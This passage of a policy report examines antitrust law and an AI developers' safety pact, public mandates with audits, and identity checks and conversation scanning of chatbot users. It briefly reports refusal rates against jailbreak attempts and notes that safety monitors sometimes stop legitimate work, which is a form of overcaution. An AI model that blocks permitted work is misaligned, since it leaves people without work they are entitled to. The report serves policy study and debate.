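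The court would then ask whether the limit was the deal's only purpose or a necessary part of a useful joint project, such as safety research. If it was the only purpose, the companies would probably lose without presenting their evidence about safety, and the subscribers' $1.8 billion in damages would triple to $5.4 billion. If it was part of a joint project, the companies could argue that safer models attract more buyers. The subscribers could answer that the companies should have shared their safety tests and let each developer decide how fast to go.

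European law would give the companies a better argument, because subscribers are among the people whose lives the pact protects. American agencies often value preventing one death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, cutting a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100, which is more than the $36 each subscriber loses. But the companies would have to prove that the pact reduces the risk and that no milder measure would work, and nobody has measured such a reduction.

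### Ways to make a pause lawful

Felstead discusses several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause after a failed safety test. The legal risk depends on what commits them to pausing.

| Design | What commits the companies | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | The contracts | Moderate, because one company's failed test also stops its rivals |
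| The companies sign a pact with one another | The pact | High |
| A statute requires all of them to pause | The state | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help make a private pause work, but they would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

Officials can reduce the uncertainty without a new law. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could still have sued. The department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue general guidance. In 2014 they told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, but according to Mondaq, that guidance doesn't necessarily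 cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Congress can grant an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill. According to Asianet Newsable, the proposal by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Companies would face less legal risk when warning a rival about a dangerous model, but a joint limit on training would remain legally risky.

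### Whether competition law should yield

Supporters of an exemption argue that competition law is only a means of protecting people. It rests on the assumption that customers who can choose among rivals will get what they want at a good price. But people pay for a chatbot because it is useful, and they have little reason to pay extra to protect the billions of others whom a catastrophe would kill. Companies competing for these customers may therefore take risks that hardly anyone would choose. Supporters conclude that the law should not preserve competition for consumers' sake if competition makes consumers more likely to die.

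The subscribers who sued accept that a company may slow down alone. Anthropic answers, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If Anthropic is right, the law forbids a joint pause that might work and leaves companies only the option of a unilateral one that achieves little.

Opponents reply that even a cartel formed for safety would give private companies the power to decide how much danger the public must accept, how long the pause should last and who may join. The companies would also profit from some of these decisions more than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise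 of geopolitics* (2026) compares the proposal to an alliance of "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase for moral reformers and profiteers who want the same restriction. It argues that the same person plays both roles in this case.

Cooperation can also make a product less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies allowed to discuss how much safety is enough could settle on too little.

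The opponents can accept that competition sometimes becomes too dangerous and still say that a legislature should decide when it has. This is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. The subscribers take a similar position. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

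Opposition to a private pact is hardest to maintain if the legislature is deadlocked and the pact would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. Someone who would still forbid it must think that private control over a market is worse than losing those lives. A more moderate opponent might allow the pact for a few months, much as people may break into a neighbour's house to put out a fire. Support for the pact is harder to defend if the companies renew the pause every year, saying the danger hasn't passed, and let nobody check that claim.

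### A public mandate with outside checks

A law could impose the same limit on every developer and have independent inspectors check compliance. Amodei has written that regulation is the most effective way to slow development, but that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

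On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

The speed limit would delay the use of each new model for building its successors by 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly little. He compares Amodei to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations of models were needed to reach a dangerous level,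 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while the speed limit would add 360 to 540.

People who want competition law to allow agreements to slow down therefore worry that a mandate may come too late or demand too little. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to independent verification, but those duties don't in themselves slow anyone down. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill was still waiting for a hearing, and that its co-author Jay Obernolte called the progress of AI legislation "frustratingly slow".

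Whether opponents of a cartel should prefer a legal limit to a pact between companies depends on what they object to. In the three-company example, a legal limit would still cost each subscriber $36, and the fourth company's customers would lose out as well. Someone who cares only about what consumers get for their money should therefore like the legal limit no better than the pact. But an opponent of private power should much prefer the legal limit, because voters can remove the legislators who set it and courts can review how officials apply it.

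Companies might still shape the law to suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that start at 10²⁵ operations. The largest models use about 100 times as much, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Sacks argued that such a low threshold would burden start-ups that adapt open-weight models, an objection also raised against SB 1047. If he is right about the lobbying, that is a good reason to raise the threshold. Legislators can debate and change a threshold in a bill, but outsiders may never see one that companies agree on privately.

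Verification is difficult under either arrangement. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't detect them reliably. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that AI has a similar problem, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference if they had full access. The blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

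Evaluators must also be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The payment gives Accenture the same reason to be lenient as California's auditors. Letting the state choose the auditor, as proposed for California, could help here too.

In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The restraint would then come from a court rather than from an agreement between the companies, but a judge has no staff of AI specialists to decide when training can safely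 resume.

Until a full regulatory system is in place, Congress could permit a pact that officials supervise and that ends on a fixed date. The US government set a precedent in 2020, when it used a Korean War-era law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic while officials oversaw their meetings. Such an exemption would meet much of the objection to private power if officials could reject the companies' terms. It would also give supporters of a slowdown some of what they want sooner than full regulation would, but only if the government took the danger seriously enough to supervise the pact properly.

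## Identity checks and monitoring of AI users

Laws and pacts that slow development restrict AI companies, but other safeguards restrict the people who use AI, by checking who they are or monitoring what they do. These safeguards are meant to stop the few who might use AI to kill or sabotage on a large scale, but they affect everyone else too. By late 2026, AI companies were using the first two measures below, and the other two were American proposals.

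| Safeguard | What it collects | Who collects it | How someone can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for advanced abilities | Government ID, sometimes a selfie, details of the user's device or employer | AI companies and their contractor | Further attempts, or an appeal to the company |
| Scanning of conversations | Messages that suggest planned violence | AI companies, which may tell the police | Mostly in court, after the report |
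| Customer checks by cloud providers | Name, address, source of payment, internet address | Companies that rent out computing power | A procedure that each provider would design |
| Location checks on chips | Rough location of each exported chip | Chip exporters, who would report to the US government | No special appeal |

### Who can use Astra's full abilities

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's internal safety rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A refusal meant to stop a criminal from using this ability to shut down a hospital's network also stops the hospital's security team from using it to repair the network.

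OpenAI therefore gave the general public a version with strict refusals and relaxed them only for approved users. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more refusals and closer monitoring. The company warned that its monitors would sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

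Approved users belong to a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, and Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. In September OpenAI promised to extend Astra's advanced abilities to Blue after the first tests. In late November it still relaxed Astra's refusals only for Red, which normally accepts only organisations, according to OpenAI's help centre. Independent security researchers therefore had almost no way to get those abilities.

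Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that protects the account at login. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that they must show a government ID and let OpenAI check signals such as the condition of their device. The contractor Persona runs the checks. In 2025 OpenAI also opened a special access programme for life-science institutions, whose researchers may be refused answers when they ask about pathogens.

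Applicants who fail may get another attempt. After that, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. People in some regions can't join at all. OpenAI has admitted that an error in its verification process caused some Blue users to lose access. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting it back.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, also through Persona, for some uses of its chatbot. Users who run out of attempts can ask Anthropic to look at their case, and users it has banned can appeal to its safety staff. That is more than OpenAI offers Daybreak applicants, but neither company describes an independent review.

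### Conversations that reach the police

OpenAI also scans ordinary conversations. When its software detects users who seem to be planning to harm others, a small team reads what they wrote and can ban them. If the team sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, it may tell the police, as Al-Sibai reported.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to the Canadian government. The following February, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers threatened to change the law quickly unless OpenAI improved its reporting, according to The Logic. O'Leary replied that the company had already loosened its criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time to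 be reported, and that it would now report an account like the one it had banned. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a 2025 meeting at which investigators wanted to report many more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. The company said that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 cases in three months. That is at least 27 times the earlier yearly rate, and violent plots are unlikely to have become 27 times as common. OpenAI did not disclose how many of these reports led to charges or how many were mistaken. It has promised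 a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not promised to include the number of mistaken reports.

Some reports have been correct. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police file also lacked the replies, which could show whether a user was making a plan or playing a part in a story that the chatbot helped to write.

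Other companies are less open about this. A consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), claims that Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so.

### Cloud customers and chips

A person can avoid a chatbot company's monitoring by running a model with open weights on rented computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal had still not become a rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions.

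Checking where chips are would help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad, and exporters would have to report any that had moved to an unauthorised location. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

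This reveals where a chip is, not how it is used, so it intrudes little on users' privacy. For the same reason, it can't stop someone in a forbidden country from renting a chip located in a permitted one; that would require checking the cloud provider's customers.

### One billion users and 1,000 planners

Suppose that 1,000 of a billion chatbot users are planning mass harm. A detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 planners and about 1 million innocent users. Because innocent users outnumber planners by about a million to one, only about 1 in 1,100 flagged users is a planner, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

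The police could not investigate a million people, so the company's staff read the flagged conversations first. In the table, strict reviewers confirm 90% of the real plans and 1% of the false alarms. Lenient reviewers, who report more readily, confirm 95% of the real plans and 5% of the false alarms.

| | Planners | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Users the software flags | 900 | 1,000,000 |
| Users whom strict reviewers report | 810 | 10,000 |
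| Users whom lenient reviewers report | 855 | 50,000 |

With strict reviewers, about 1 in 13 reports to the police is correct, up from 1 in 1,100. But the reviewers dismiss 90 real planners, in addition to the 100 the software missed. Lenient reviewers would catch 45 more planners but report 40,000 more innocent people, nearly 900 for each additional planner. OpenAI moved in this direction when it loosened its criteria after talking to outside experts, though nobody outside the company knows its real error rates.

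The second stage also reduces privacy. Software alone can scan a billion users without any person learning what they wrote, but the second stage has strangers read the conversations of a million innocent people. At 15 minutes each, this would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 reviewers. If the company repeated the scan every month and flagged different people each time, staff would read the conversations of 12 million innocent users a year. The assumed 1% error rate may also be too low, because the reviewers see only the conversations that look most like real plans. They could mistake a crime novelist's research for a real plan as easily as the software did.

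The company could instead monitor only people who ask for dangerous abilities. Suppose 1 million users ask for help with attacking computer systems or handling pathogens, including 500 of the planners. The same detector would then flag 450 planners and about 1,000 innocent users, so almost a third of its flags would be correct before human review. The company would not monitor the other 500 planners at all.

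### The proportionality test

Under human-rights law, a government facing such a trade-off may interfere with privacy only under a clear law, for a legitimate aim, and with a measure that passes the proportionality test. The measure must be suitable (it helps to achieve the aim) and necessary (no less intrusive measure would do as well), and its benefits must be in balance with the harm it does to people's rights. Human-rights treaties bind governments rather than companies, so the test would apply directly to scanning required by law, such as a law the Canadian ministers might have proposed.

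Suppose a country required every chatbot company to scan all conversations for plans of mass killing, have staff read the flagged ones and report the credible ones to police. Preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim, and the measure would probably be suitable because it only has to help achieve that aim. Van Rootselaar's second account shows that people can evade a ban, but software found the first account eight months before the shooting.

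The argument for scanning everyone's conversations with AI systems is stronger for shootings than for the catastrophes that worry people most, because it depends on what the attacker needs from the AI. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need its expert help, so refusing dangerous requests and checking the identity of specialists could prevent the attack without scanning everyone's messages. Someone with a rifle doesn't need that help, so refusals wouldn't stop them, but a scan could alert the police if they had confided in the chatbot.

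The last step compares the benefits with the harm, and safeguards can change the result. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA profiles of unconvicted people indefinitely, regardless of the suspected offence. In 2021 it allowed governments to intercept communications in bulk, but only with independent authorisation and supervision throughout. By those standards, the scanning law would need a short time limit on keeping mistaken flags, an outside body to check the reviewers, and a way for people to learn that the company had reported them and to complain.

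A court would also need to know how many innocent people the system exposes for each attack it prevents. OpenAI has not published this figure, so a law based on its current practice should fail at this step. If the system had low error rates and firm safeguards, the law might pass for threats to life, but using the same system to catch shoplifters would be hard to justify.

### The civil-liberties case

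Civil libertarians object that monitoring changes the behaviour of people whom nobody ever reports. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, although reading them is legal and useful. Chatbot users have more to keep private, since many of them discuss illness, sex or violent thoughts that frighten them. If monitoring stops them from asking for help, it could cause some harm of the kind it aims to prevent.

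Identity checks also end anonymity. A dissident may want to ask how to protect a phone from the police without linking the question to a passport. OpenAI may demand a government ID from any user, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. The documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor.

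Surveillance powers can also be turned to new purposes. Ministers had defended one set of British powers as a tool against serious crime, but in 2008 the council in the English town of Poole used them to check whether a family lived in a school's catchment area. Stored conversations could be put to new uses in the same way. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026, not including the company's own reports to police. A country that builds a system to find mass murderers could later use it to find tax evaders or protesters by changing only what the software looks for.

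The burdens also fall unequally. The Dutch tax authority's risk model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality, and a detector of violent plans could make similar mistakes about people who speak a particular dialect or practise a particular religion. Suppose a service has 1 billion users, 50 million of them from a minority, and the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of the minority and 0.1% of everyone else. The minority would be 5% of users but about 14% of the innocent people flagged. A police visit may also be more dangerous for people from the minority. Identity checks exclude others altogether, including people who have no passport or live where the programme isn't available.

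Supporters of monitoring can answer some of these objections with better design, such as deleting mistaken flags, testing the detector on different groups and having an outside body hear appeals. But better design can't remove the first objection, because people who know that somebody may read their words will write more cautiously even if every reader is fair.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

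The best-known argument for strong monitoring comes from Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. In the default condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what is strictly forbidden, countries can't reliably cooperate to solve their most serious common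 problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Bostrom's main example of a black ball is a bomb that anybody could make at home, an example the argument about publishing model weights also relies on. To survive it, a society would have to stop nearly every attempt. Suppose 1,000 people want to use such a weapon and everyone the police miss succeeds. For a 90% chance that nobody succeeds, the police would have to catch these people about 99.99% of the time, while the two-stage system above, with strict reviewers, catches 81%.

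Bostrom imagines a surveillance system in which everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would monitor the recordings, and officers would intervene within minutes if something looked suspicious. He admits that a tyrant could abuse this system, and he does not conclude that governments should build it. He argues that his vulnerable world hypothesis gives them some reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, though other considerations might outweigh that reason.

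His argument does little to support the way companies now scan chatbots. If AI could give anyone a black ball, a detector that missed 190 of 1,000 planners would not save civilisation. If it can't, scanning has to be justified by its use against ordinary crimes. His argument better supports restricting the dangerous ability itself, as OpenAI did with Astra, because the police have far fewer people to watch if only a few thousand approved users can get expert help with a weapon.

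People with the catastrophe-focused view also argue that moderate monitoring may leave people freer in the end, because a disaster would bring harsher controls than anything they propose. The United States enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect the phone records of most Americans.

This reply assumes that existing monitoring would not make the controls imposed after a disaster much harsher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moderate monitoring takes away 4 units of liberty and the controls after a disaster would remove a further 100. If monitoring lowers the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%, the expected loss of liberty falls from 10 units to 9. But a government that already runs a monitoring system can tighten it more easily. If the controls after a disaster would then remove 130 units, the expected loss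 with monitoring is 10.5 units, more than the 10 expected without it. The history that supports the prediction of a harsh reaction also supports the civil libertarians' fear that emergency powers remain after the emergency.

### Size of the risk, or rights that limit what may be done about it

One can find out which kind of disagreement this is by increasing the benefit and seeing who changes their mind. Suppose Programme B in the fund example works by scanning every conversation. It saves 80,000 lives in expectation, but staff read the messages of a million innocent people and report 10,000 of them to the police. Some opponents will say that B's effect is exaggerated, or too small to justify so many false reports. They are weighing harms against benefits, so they should accept the scan if it saved 8 million lives instead.

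Other opponents think people have a right not to have their private conversations searched unless there is a reason to suspect them. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints, because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of even a very good goal. Most people who believe in side constraints allow exceptions, but only when the stakes are extreme. Someone who sets the threshold at a million lives would reject the scan if 80,000 lives were at stake and accept it if 8 million were.

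Human-rights law contains both ideas. The ban on torture is absolute, so no estimate of risk can justify torture, but governments may limit privacy if the limit is proportionate. European Union law adds that a limit must respect the essence of the right. In 2015 the EU's highest court found that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates that essence, so no benefit can justify it. Bostrom's tags would almost certainly fail this test if the state ran them. It is less clear whether a law that has companies scan conversations and pass on only a few would fail, since the authorities would never see most of the messages.

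The dispute over Astra is mainly about facts and fair treatment. Hardly anyone claims a right to develop cyberweapons anonymously, and many critics would be satisfied by better evidence about who misuses the model and a way to appeal to an independent reviewer. The dispute over scanning everyone would continue even if both sides agreed on how likely harm is, because some opponents object to the search itself.

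Few people with the catastrophe-focused view would make everybody wear a camera and microphone at home to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, even though they would accept the 80,000 lives this would save in expectation as a reason for many other sacrifices. Those who refuse agree with civil libertarians that some intrusions are too great for a benefit of that size. The two groups disagree about whether scanning chatbot conversations is one of those intrusions.
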